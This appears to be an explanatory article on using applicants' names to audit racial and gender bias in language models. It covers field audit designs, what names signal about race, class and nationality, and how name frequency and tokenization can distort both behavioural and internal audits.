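# Using internal representations of names to audit demographic bias in language models

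## How does an audit with names work, and what does it mean to look inside a model?

A correspondence audit tests for discrimination by submitting matched applications that differ only in a cue to group membership, usually the applicant's name, and comparing the outcomes. Social scientists and government agencies have audited employers, landlords and other decision-makers this way for at least fifty years. More recently, researchers have applied the method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can score job applications and loan files.

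Most of these are behavioural audits, in which the researcher controls what goes into the model and records what comes out. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model turns text into an answer. In an internal audit, a researcher uses the weights to record the intermediate results that the model computes between the name and the answer, and can alter them to see whether the answer changes. An internal audit takes more work than a behavioural one and needs access that outsiders often lack, so its value depends on whether it reveals anything about discrimination that a well-designed test of outputs would miss.

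### Two field experiments

Language-model researchers most often copy a design from a study of the labour market. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. For most advertisements, they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

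"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" took its first names from Massachusetts birth records of 1974 to 1979, using names far more common in one racial group than in the other. The researchers then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would attribute to each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many respondents did not perceive these names as distinctively Black, even though they were in the birth records.

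Of the 4,870 résumés, 9.65% of those with white names received a callback, compared with 6.45% of those with Black names. Résumés with white names therefore received about 50% more callbacks, and the gap of 3.2 percentage points was about what eight more years of work experience would have added. Callback rates rose from 8.5% for weaker résumés to 10.8% for stronger ones when the name was white, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% when it was Black, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

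An experiment of this size can find an average gap but reveals little about any one company. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters published *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, a study large enough to examine both the average gap and individual companies. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large firms. They aimed for 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county, and eight applications per job, in four pairs. Within each pair, they randomly chose which application got a Black name and which got a white one. Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names within thirty days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of about 2.1 percentage points.

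The racial gap varied widely between firms. After correcting for sampling error, Kline and colleagues estimated its standard deviation across firms at 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gap. They identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants and expected only about one of these to be a false positive. Men and women fared equally on average, but the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across firms because some favoured men and others favoured women.

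### What the experiment estimates

In a comparison of real Black and white applicants, employers may have seen differences that the data leave out. Randomly assigning names to résumés solves this problem because the résumés in the two groups then have the same schooling, experience and addresses on average. A gap in callbacks larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the names.

The quantity at stake, the audit estimand, is the average change in outcome when only the name changes. Write *Y*ᵢ(*n*) for the outcome of application *i* when it bears the name *n*, with 1 for a callback and 0 for none. The estimand is then the average, over all the applications and over the names on the two lists, of

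*Y*ᵢ(white name) − *Y*ᵢ(Black name)

with everything else in application *i* held fixed. A positive value means an advantage for white names. In the field nobody observes both terms for the same application and the same employer, since an employer who received one résumé twice under two names would notice. Randomisation recovers the average without them. But an average near zero can arise in two ways: the name may matter to no one, or gains in some places may cancel losses in others, as with gender in the study of large firms.

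Strictly, an audit with names measures the effect of a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that their effects concern "the racial soundingness of names". Drawing conclusions about race requires a further inference, and philosophers and statisticians have argued about how it works. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed that researchers study the effect of perceived race, because no experimenter can change a person's actual race while keeping everything else about the person the same. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, agrees that the employer's response to the name is what matters but thinks the proposal asks for too much detail, because one can establish that a company discriminated without knowing who on the hiring committee perceived what, or when. On Weinberger's account,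 the experimenter manipulates a signal, and the manipulation is informative about race only because the name is a reliable sign of race.

An audit with names depends on name-signal validity, which is how far a name conveys the intended group, and only that group, to the person or model reading it. Some employers may not notice the name or recognise it as a sign of race, and then the measured gap understates their response to race. The rest of the application can also affect what a name conveys. Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, points out that the perceived social contrast between an Emily and a Latisha may shrink considerably once both have top mathematics degrees from Harvard. Rose therefore wants researchers to measure how much a cue shifts perceived race before they interpret its effect on decisions.

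Ensuring that a name signals only the intended group is harder, because names also suggest social class and much else. Kline and colleagues tested whether contact rates differed among first names within the same race and gender, and found no statistically significant differences. That fits the view that the names worked mainly as signals of race and gender, though with only about 1,100 applications per first name, the test could plausibly have missed modest differences.

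A more radical objection is that the separation is impossible in principle. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, published in the *Law & Society Review* in 2024, argues that people often form their perceptions of race and of other decision-relevant features together, so no experiment could isolate the perception of race. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue more practically that if race is a bundle of components, a researcher can still vary one of them, such as exposure to a racial cue, and measure what follows. This more modest approach is enough for an audit, as long as nobody describes the result as the effect of race as a whole.

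The gap between name and race also matters legally. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected characteristic) from disparate impact (using a neutral-looking rule that harms one group without good justification). Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) argue in *What's in a Name?*, a large audit of language models, that such audits bear on disparate impact because they identify the effect of names. Kline and colleagues hold that an employer whose decision depends on the race a name suggests has engaged in disparate treatment.

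### The same experiment on a language model

The design needs few changes to work on language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) combined about 6,000 real job postings with invented candidates. Each pair of profiles matched in education, employment history, age and gender and differed only in first and last name. In the prompt, the text that a model receives, the researchers told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no". They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, so that the model should always give its highest-scoring answer.

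The racial gap is the share of "yes" answers for white names minus the share for Black names. Only pairs in which the two names get different answers affect it. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. That difference of 510 out of 24,024 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Newer models in the same study showed no gap or one favoring Black names.

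A yes-or-no answer can miss bias, because a name can make a model much less favourable without changing its answer. Auditors can instead ask for a quantity such as a salary offer, as Salinas and colleagues did, or look at the scores behind the answer. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a Bank of England study of mortgage decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) restricted the model to the answers "A" for approve and "B" for deny and recorded the score it gave to each. The answer with the larger score is the decision, and the difference between the two scores measures how close the decision was.

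Some things are easier than with employers. The same model can process both versions of an application, with no memory of the earlier one, so the researcher observes both terms of the estimand directly. The researcher can also put the manipulation check to the decision-maker itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to ask passers-by in Chicago what a name suggested and hope that employers would agree. In 2024 Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, made eight versions of each of 801 real applications for teaching jobs, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, and asked the models to state the applicant's race and gender. The answers mostly matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. (A model that can name the group when someone asks need not draw on it when it rates the applicant.)

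Repeated runs do not always agree, however, so a difference between two names may be noise. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, caution that even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers, because two of the services they used added randomness they could not control. Salinas and colleagues ran every combination of name and prompt through the model 100 times. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), another hiring audit, reruns the unchanged CV to show how much scores vary between identical runs.

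Language models have no natural population of decisions to sample. Bertrand and Mullainathan sampled Sunday job advertisements in two cities, and Kline and colleagues sampled vacancies at particular firms, so each result describes real decisions by employers. When auditing a model, the researcher writes the prompts and has no census of the prompts companies use to sample from. Sending more requests makes the result more precise only for the prompts and models chosen.

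The evidence on how much an audit's format affects its results is mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models the same hiring, lending and medical files and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates. Rewording the instructions for the hiring files made no detectable difference, but the order of the candidates did. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect about as large as any demographic effect they measured, or larger. When they asked the models what an undisguised side-by-side comparison was for, 89% of the answers identified it as a test of fairness or bias. Employers who receive one plausible résumé among hundreds have no such clue that they are being tested. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that each use of a model needs its own audit, which seems right, though it leaves little room for general statements about whether language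 models discriminate.

### Following a name through a model

A short hiring prompt like those in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) can illustrate what an internal audit examines. The prompt gives a job title, the name Lakisha Washington, years of experience, a degree and a number of referrals, then asks for "Yes" or "No". A second copy is identical except that the name is Emily Walsh.

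The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name like Emily is likely to be a single token, while Lakisha may break into two or three. The model looks up a list of numbers for each token. The list has 2,048 entries in Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model that Nguyen and Tan studied.

These lists then pass through this model's 18 layers. In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens into each token's list, and a small network then processes each list separately. Both operations add their results to the numbers already there instead of overwriting them. The running total at each token, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation.

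In models of this type, attention draws only on the current and earlier tokens, so the activations at the job title, which comes before the name, are identical in both prompts. They first differ at the name. Attention can carry this difference to later tokens, so the activation at the word for the degree may already contain some information about whether the name was Lakisha or Emily. The activation at the last token of the prompt can combine information from the name, the experience, the degree and the referrals.

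The model produces its answer at that last token. After the final layer, it converts the activation there into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the decision depends on whether "Yes" scores higher than "No". Any effect the name has on the decision must therefore be present in that activation, which is why Tripathy and Buckmann compare activations at the final token. Other researchers also examine activations at the name itself, where the differences begin.

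A model with eighteen layers of 2,048 numbers each has 36,864 internal numbers for a single token, compared with one word of output. None of these numbers is labeled, and engineers did not set any of them aside for race or gender. If the model represents the group that a name suggests, it probably does so as a pattern across many numbers, which researchers have to find with statistical methods.

### Encoded, used, outcome-altering

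Once researchers can inspect a model's activations, the claim that it "knows" an applicant's race becomes ambiguous. Much of the disagreement over internal audits comes from treating separate questions as one.

A group is *encoded* if it can be recovered from the model's activations, for example with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts an attribute from them. This is a low bar, and meeting it is not in itself unfair. A model must represent something about gender to correctly continue a sentence about Emily with "she". *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes a similar point about associations in a model's answers. Linking a surname to an elite university does not by itself show that the model will favour that surname in a later decision.

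A model *uses* the demographic group if the computation that leads to its answer depends on it. Reading activations cannot establish this, because the residual stream can contain information that doesn't affect the scores for "Yes" and "No". The researcher has to change the part of the activation that represents the group, leave the rest alone, and see whether the answer changes.

The audit estimand captures whether the group *alters outcomes* when people run the model as usual and change only the name. A model can use the group and still show no gap in its decisions, either because the shift in scores is too small to turn a "Yes" into a "No" or because shifts in opposite directions cancel. If swapping names does change decisions, the model must encode and use something about the names, but this could be spelling, rarity or social class instead of race.

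In their mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer Google model, approved matched applications with Black and white names at equal rates. But the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer almost to the end, and when the researchers added that difference back in at the middle layers, many decisions flipped. They conclude that fair outputs can hide a bias that still matters for decisions. However, they added the difference at 5 to 40 times its natural size. The result shows that the model's decisions can be made to depend on this difference, but it does not by itself show that they depend on it for ordinary applications.

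## What does a name reveal about race, gender and class?

Behavioural and internal audits both start from lists of names sorted by group. In an internal audit, researchers often average the activations for each list and use the difference between the averages to represent race or gender. Anything else that distinguishes the lists also contributes to that difference. If the Black names also suggest poverty, or if many readers don't associate them with any race, both kinds of audit measure something other than a response to race.

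Researchers have often used names to signal race without first testing how people perceive them. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found 89 correspondence audits since 1970 that used names this way, and researchers had tested the names first in only 17.5% of them. More than a third of the audits reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from a list in a 2005 book by Levitt and Dubner.

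### Who has a distinctively Black name?

Black and white parents in the United States drew on much the same names until the late 1960s. Fryer and Levitt (2004), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, used California birth records to study how these parents' choices diverged. *If Shemekia were Sally would she earn more?*, a 2003 Marginal Revolution post about an early version of the paper, quotes its finding that over 40% of Black girls born in California in recent years had a name that no white girl born there in the same year received. Most Asian parents chose from the same names as white parents.

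Distinctively Black names also became a sign of class. Fryer and Levitt found them more often in poorer areas and among children of less educated parents. According to a history of Black names on the economics site VoxEU, this link was weak at the start of the 1970s and grew quickly during that decade. The names Bertrand and Mullainathan used date from the same decade.

When Fryer and Levitt compared people born into similar circumstances, those with distinctively Black names did no worse as adults than the others. This seems to conflict with the audits, though both results could be true. An employer who doesn't call someone back because of their name may be one who would have rejected them at the interview anyway, in which case the name would have little effect on their career.

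Most Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name. Gaddis calculates that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers gave more often than white mothers did. An audit that compares Lakisha with Emily therefore provides no direct evidence about Black applicants called Anthony or Ashley. Some children with distinctively Black names also have mothers who are not Black. About 80% of the children named Jamal had Black mothers, but only 56% of those named Keisha did.

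### How often do people recognise the intended race?

To find out how people read these names, Gaddis recruited 7,881 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each respondent saw 20 names and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each one. The 200 first names came from New York birth records, which list the mother's race and education, so Gaddis could pick names that had similar shares of Black mothers but differed in class. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the boys given the name had Black mothers. But 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari.

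Some respondents saw only a first name. Others saw it with a surname typical of Black, white or Hispanic Americans.

| Share of answers matching the intended race | Black first names | White first names |
|---|---|---|
| No surname | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| Surname typical of the same group | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| Black name with white surname, or the reverse | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Mothers' education in the lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
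| Mothers' education in the middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Mothers' education in the highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

(The white figures by education are low partly because they include names shown with Hispanic surnames, which few people read as white.)

Individual names varied even more. When the first names were paired with a Black surname, over 95% of respondents read DaShawn, Tanisha and Jamal as Black, but fewer than 65% read Bria, Sade or Jasmine that way.

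The effect of poor recognition on the measured gap is easy to calculate. Suppose that employers respond only to perceived race, and that perceiving an applicant as Black lowers the callback rate by *D* points. If a share *p* of employers perceive the Black names as Black, and a share *q* wrongly perceive the white names as Black, then the measured gap is

(*p* − *q*) × *D*

If *D* is 3 points and *q* is zero, names that 92% of employers recognise would produce a gap of about 2.8 points. Names that 60% recognise would produce a gap of 1.8 points, even though employers discriminate equally in both cases.

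A list of the names people recognise best gives a clearer racial signal, but it is likely to carry a stronger class signal too, because the Black names people recognise best are those that less educated mothers choose. This trade-off affects almost every audit that uses names.

It may also explain some conflicting results. Gaddis points to three audits from around the same time that compared for-profit colleges with others and reached quite different findings about race. In one, the researchers signalled a Black applicant with a generic or white first name and a Black surname, and found no racial discrimination. The audits differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

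*Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides researchers with ratings of 600 full names by 4,026 US residents. The most widely recognised names were Thomas Wagner (93% read it as white), Wei Li (91%, Asian), Lakisha Jackson (89%, Black), and Julio Perez and Guadalupe Rodriguez (both 87.5%, Hispanic). Respondents identified names from their own group more often (85% of the time) than names from other groups (71%). Crabtree and colleagues recommend using several names per group because a result from one name may hold only for that name.

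*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) covers more first names and more traits, with race ratings for 1,000 first names and 21 surnames, and ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. These characteristics vary widely even among names associated with the same race and gender, so two audits can both use well-recognised Black women's names that suggest quite different people.

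### What else does a name change?

Survey researchers call the missing condition information equivalence. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) points out that people who learn one fact about a scenario revise their beliefs about other facts. For example, someone who reads that a country is a democracy also changes their guess about where it is. An experiment isolates the intended attribute only if all its versions lead people to the same beliefs about everything else in the scenario.

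For an audit, let *C* be a background feature such as the applicant's social class. Information equivalence requires that, for every value *c*,

P(*C* = *c* | white name, application) = P(*C* = *c* | Black name, application)

where P is the reader's belief after seeing the whole application. Randomly assigning the names does nothing to secure this, because the reader forms beliefs about class after seeing the name.

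Surveys show that the condition often fails. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) combined five surveys with 11,530 respondents and 1,000 full names. Respondents thought people with white and Asian names had more education and income than people with Black names, and ranked people with Hispanic names lowest. Three of these surveys also supplied the ratings in the 2023 name set, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Those three asked about race before income and education, which might have encouraged racial stereotypes, but a fourth, with 5,631 respondents, asked only about class and produced much the same ranking.

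In the fifth survey, respondents read that a named person had a high school diploma, a degree from a public university or a degree from an Ivy League university. They placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with white names who had the same education. The gap was considerably smaller for Ivy League graduates, but it did not disappear. This supports Rose's argument that the rest of an application changes what a name conveys. It also suggests that class is a bigger problem in housing audits, where a short enquiry may not mention education, than in hiring audits with full résumés.

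Names can also signal age. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most do so strongly, and that people were much more likely to read older-sounding names as white than as Black. Birth records are a poor guide to perceived age because the age people guess from a name poorly matches the average age of those who have it.

Researchers disagree about whether such beliefs affect decisions. *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (Landgrave and Weller, 2022) combined a survey about names with an audit of US state legislators. Names changed beliefs about minority status, class and migrant status, and legislators replied less often to people whose names suggested a lower class, even within the same racial group. The survey covered only twelve names, all male, as Crabtree and colleagues note. *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* (Butler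 and Homola, 2017) combined an audit using many aliases with detailed public records, and concluded that people respond mainly to the race a name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found little evidence that employers infer class from names.

Researchers disagree partly about what to measure. Public records and birth certificates describe the circumstances of people with a given name, but an employer acts on an impression. In their 2022 paper, Crabtree and colleagues argue that Americans often misjudge economic conditions, so records are a weak substitute for asking people what they think. Yet a survey that asks about class also prompts people to think about it, and a hiring manager reading résumés may never think about class. The surveys show that names can suggest class, but it is still unclear how much of the callback gap this explains.

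### Is the bundle a flaw?

A good reply to all this is that real employers and models also respond to the whole bundle of associations. An applicant named Lakisha cannot signal her race without the other associations her name carries. If an employer assumes that she is poor because he thinks she is Black, that assumption is part of how racial discrimination works. Holding perceived class fixed would remove some of the effect that the audit was meant to measure. Crabtree and colleagues describe this view as treating the bundle as a "feature, not a bug", and they do not think either view is right for every study.

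On this view, an auditor can claim that a system treats applicants with certain names worse than equally qualified applicants with other names. That is enough to object to the system, and a company deciding whether to use a screening model needs to know it. But the auditor cannot say whether the system responds to race, class or both, and cannot assume the result applies to Black applicants with different names.

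Researchers who see it as a flaw that names signal class along with race look for Black and white names that suggest the same class. A gap between such names is better evidence of a response to race itself, but the comparison assumes that perceived race does not cause perceived class. Many Black names that suggest a higher class are also harder to recognize as Black. If the gap between Jabari and Jake is smaller than the gap between DaQuan and Jake, the reason may be class or a weaker racial signal.

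A more informative design varies class separately, for example by pairing each name with different levels of education in the application, so the researcher can see whether the racial gap changes with class. This is especially important for internal audits. A researcher who removes a direction from a model's activations and calls it "race" is claiming that the direction represents race and not class or something else the names signal. A difference between two ordinary name lists cannot support that claim.

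### Surnames, Hispanic and Asian names, and borders

Surnames are of limited use for signalling that someone is Black. Gaddis reports that only nine of the 1,000 most common US surnames belong mostly to Black people. Of those in the survey, Washington has the highest share of Black people, at 90%. Surnames are a much stronger signal for Hispanic applicants. When Gaddis combined white first names with surnames such as Gonzalez or Hernandez, only 17.8% of respondents read the names as white.

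People also infer nationality from Hispanic names. In the 2023 ratings by Crabtree and colleagues, respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen than someone with a white name. An employer who rejects an applicant named José may be reacting to ethnicity, to a guess about immigration status or to both.

The term "Asian name" covers at least two different cues. A third of the names in that set combined an English first name with an Asian surname, and respondents thought these people were more likely to be citizens than people whose first name and surname were both Asian. An audit that uses Wei Li therefore tests something different from one that uses Kevin Li. American readers are also less certain of the gender of Chinese and Indian first names than of white, Black or Hispanic ones, which makes these names harder to use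 in audits that vary both race and gender.

Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and the same name can have different associations elsewhere. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, give the examples of Jean, a woman's name in English and a man's in French, and Sameer, which suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. Researchers have built name sets for other countries, such as *Perceived Biological and Social Characteristics of a Representative Set of German First Names*, which provides ratings of 2,000 names for perceived sex, foreign origin and familiarity. Language models learn from text from many countries, so the gender a model associates with Jean may depend on the language of the prompt or on a city mentioned in the CV.

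### Does a model read names as people do?

A model may interpret a name differently from people, even when nearly everyone in a survey recognises it. The simplest check is to ask the model, as Gaebler and colleagues did. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 30 full names to ten people and four language models.

People and models both identified the intended race every time. People identified the intended gender in 97.3% of ratings, and the models all agreed on it for 93% of the names. Judgments of class varied more. People judged Black names to be of lower status in 56% of ratings and never judged white names that way. One model gave Black names a lower status 93% of the time, while Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, never did. The same list of names can therefore carry a strong class signal for one model and none for another, at least when researchers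 ask the models about class.

People judged 95% of the Hispanic names to belong to someone born abroad, compared with 70% for a Llama model and 100% for Qwen. Morla and colleagues therefore do not interpret any result for Hispanic names as an effect of race. They also expected people to rate white names the easiest to pronounce, but Black names were rated easiest. The researchers recruited the ten volunteers themselves, and the group is too small to support many conclusions about people in general, though large enough to show that the models disagree with one another about class.

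These tests presented each name alone, while an audit puts it inside a longer prompt. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested names in longer prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They put a line such as "User name is Tyrone" before a request for advice and asked the model whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race. They did the same with three other cues: an explicit label, African American dialect and an earlier conversation with a Black user.

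| Share of prompts with a Black cue for which the model inferred a Black user | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversation (two datasets) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

Llama-3.1 8B correctly identified about 98% of the users with white names because it answered "White" for nearly everyone. An auditor who checks only the white names, or reports only the average, would miss this.

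The contrast with the perfect scores in *AgentFairBench* probably has several causes. Tonneau and colleagues supplied only first names, and surnames help to identify race. They also told the models, when uncertain, to choose whichever race was more plausible given the language patterns of the US population, an instruction that may have favoured "White". Still, a model that recognises a name in isolation may not treat it as a sign of race in the middle of a request about overtime pay.

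A model's answers about a name are also imperfect evidence of how it processes the name, as Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor with access to the weights can examine what the model encodes more directly, for example by training a probe on activations from names whose usual racial association is known, then testing it on new names inside the actual hiring prompt. A good result would show that the model encodes a difference between the groups of names even if it answers "Unknown" when asked. But the probe learns whatever separates the groups. If the Black names also suggest a lower class, or are rarer and split into more tokens, the probe can succeed without detecting race, so auditors still need to choose names carefully.

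### How do names compare with other cues?

Tonneau and colleagues also tested whether an audit's results would change if it used a cue other than names. They started with 501 questions that users might ask about medical symptoms, starting salaries and legal problems, chosen so that the right answer did not depend on race or gender. They then varied the wording, jobs and cities and used four types of cue, which produced 14.8 million prompts.

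The names came from three lists of 200 that had very little overlap. The explicit labels were short notes such as "User is a Black male". For dialect, a model translated each request into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations. The earlier conversations were real exchanges between chatbots and Black or white Americans, often about unrelated subjects such as email or travel.

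For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the model's answer without a demographic cue from its answer with one, which could be a name, an explicit label or dialect. They then compared these shifts between cues. The three lists of Black names produced almost identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99. Shifts from names and explicit labels for the same group correlated at about 0.84, while shifts from dialect correlated with those from the other cues at only about 0.49.

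Black and white names also produced nearly identical shifts, again with a correlation of about 0.99. Most of the change from adding a name to a prompt would therefore occur with any name. A researcher who compared a prompt with a Black name to one with no name would confuse this general effect with the effect of race.

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues compared average outcomes for Black and white users in each of the nine combinations of model and task. In eight of the nine, at least one pair of cues gave statistically clear gaps in opposite directions. The same was true of eight of the nine comparisons between men and women. They then identified the result that most cues gave in each combination (favours Black users, favours white users, or no difference) and counted how often a single cue gave a different result, which was 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

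In these figures, "no difference" counts as a separate result, so a cue can disagree with the majority without showing the opposite difference. With millions of prompts, even tiny gaps are statistically clear. For GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratio of Black to white outcomes ranged only from 0.999 to 1.018 across cues. The majority can also be wrong. Names rarely disagreed with it, and never did for gender, but three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names that behaved almost identically, so names influenced the majority more than dialect did, which was a single cue.

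Some of the disagreement comes from features unrelated to race. An earlier conversation makes a prompt several times longer, and dialect changes the wording of the request. The reading level of the prompt predicted the answer in all nine combinations. OLMo2-7B never inferred that a user writing in dialect was Black, yet it recommended salaries about 8% lower to these users. The model can disadvantage people who write this way without identifying them as Black, and an audit based on names would not detect this.

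Vedula and colleagues give a similar example for religion. When a question invited a stereotype about a person called Mohammed, Llama-3.1 8B declined to answer, as it did for a person described as Muslim. When the question described someone who prays five times a day, the model gave the stereotyped answer. Vedula and colleagues also looked for such characteristics for race, but dropped race from their test because people did not agree closely enough on any of them.

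Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each separately. Which cues are realistic depends on how the model is used. The input to a chatbot that gives advice may include a user's dialect and past conversations but no name. A job application nearly always includes a name, usually alongside a work history and text in standard English, so names are a reasonable place to start when auditing models that screen applications.

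## Can name frequency and spelling be mistaken for race or gender?

A model could respond differently to two lists of names even if both suggest the same class, age and nationality. Some names appear far more often than others in the model's training text, and some take up one token while others take up three. Frequency and token count both vary with race and gender, so either can produce a gap that an auditor might wrongly attribute to race.

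### Why do minority names tend to be rarer and longer?

Minority groups have fewer members, so their names tend to appear less often in text. News sites and encyclopedias also cover some people far more than others.

Rare names tend to take up more tokens. Developers commonly build a model's vocabulary by starting with single characters, then repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Each joined pair becomes a new piece, until the vocabulary is full. Short, common names end up as one token. For example, Emily can be a single token, while Emilee splits into "Emi" and "lee" (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026, *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*).

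Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, documented both patterns in four early language models (BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet). They counted how often 3,757 US first names occurred in the models' training text or in public approximations of it. More frequent names were more likely to be a single token, with correlations from 0.63 in T5 to 0.84 in BERT. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 12 tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, including those of recent models such as GPT-5. The first two columns of figures below come from Wolfe and Caliskan, and the last comes from Nayeem and Rafiei, who used 7,469 fairly common names from Florida's voter records.

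| Names associated with | Median occurrences in a copy of GPT-2's training text | Single token in BERT | Single token in at least one of 12 tokenizers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 13,593 | 61.9% | 64.8% |
| Black men | 12,138 | 56.3% | 25.2% |
| Asian men | 4,172 | 33.1% | 57.3% |
| Hispanic men | 2,215 | 32.9% | 37.5% |
| White women | 2,142 | 30.8% | 35.1% |
| Asian women | 1,458 | 21.8% | 35.6% |
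| Black women | 1,034 | 8.1% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic women | 679 | 12.2% | 16.7% |

Gender makes at least as much difference as race here, so audits that compare men's and women's names face the same problem. The size of the problem also depends on the list of names. Black men's names are almost as common as white men's in Wolfe and Caliskan's list, but far less likely than white men's to be single tokens in Nayeem and Rafiei's. Wolfe and Caliskan assigned each name to the race that more of its bearers identified with than any other, while Nayeem and Rafiei required a share of at least 70%. The looser rule lets in names that many white men also have, which may be why the Black men's names on Wolfe and Caliskan's list are more common.

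Frequency and length explain only part of the racial and gender differences in how names are tokenized. Nayeem and Rafiei estimated that, among names of equal length and equal frequency in Florida voter records, the odds of being a single token were 0.42 times as high for Black names as for white names, and 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's. But a name's frequency among Florida voters is only a rough guide to its frequency in text, so some of the remaining difference may come from how often the names appear in text.

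### How could rarity change an answer?

A model can process a rare name differently from a common one without associating either with a race. Training adjusts a token's embedding when the token appears in the text, so a rare name's embedding reflects only a few contexts. If the tokenizer splits the name into pieces, which also occur in other words, the model has to combine their embeddings in later layers. The extra tokens also push the rest of the application to later positions in the prompt.

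To see how rarity affects activations, Wolfe and Caliskan took 1,000 Reddit comments containing the name Taylor and replaced it with each of the other names. They measured how similar each name's activations were across comments. Rarer names had more similar activations in all four models, with correlations between frequency and similarity of −0.52 to −0.76. Wolfe and Caliskan concluded that the models had fitted rare names too closely to the few contexts in which those names had appeared, and so drew less on new contexts.

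The link between rarity and bias was much less consistent. In BERT, the rarer a minority name was, the more closely the model associated it with unpleasant words (a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness). This correlation disappeared when the researchers used a shorter list of words, and GPT-2 didn't show it with either list. For women's names, BERT showed the opposite pattern, making the stereotypical association with family instead of career more strongly when the name was more common.

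Nayeem and Rafiei looked for an effect of token count in newer models. They matched 200 pairs of names within the same racial and gender group. In each pair, one name was a single token and the other was two or three tokens. Each prompt described an applicant and ended "In one adjective, [name] seems". At a middle layer, they measured how likely the model was to continue with words such as "competent" or "unreliable", and weighted each word by how positive or negative it was.

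For an internship application, single-token names scored higher at the middle layer in all three models, by 0.200 in Qwen3-4B but only 0.013 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.004 in Ministral-3B. By the final output, the average gap had reversed to −0.100, in favour of the longer names. An auditor who looked only at the middle layer would have been wrong about which names the output favoured. The names in each pair may also have differed in how often they appeared in training, so the middle-layer gap may not come from token count.

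### A gap without a race effect

Suppose a model gives an application 60 points if the applicant's name is common and 56 if it is rare, regardless of the race the name suggests. An auditor tests ten white names and ten Black names.

| | Common names (60 points) | Rare names (56 points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 8 | 2 | 59.2 |
| Black names | 3 | 7 | 57.2 |

The white names score two points higher on average, even though race plays no part in the scoring. The gap equals the difference in the share of common names times the advantage of having one:

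(0.8 − 0.3) × 4 = 2

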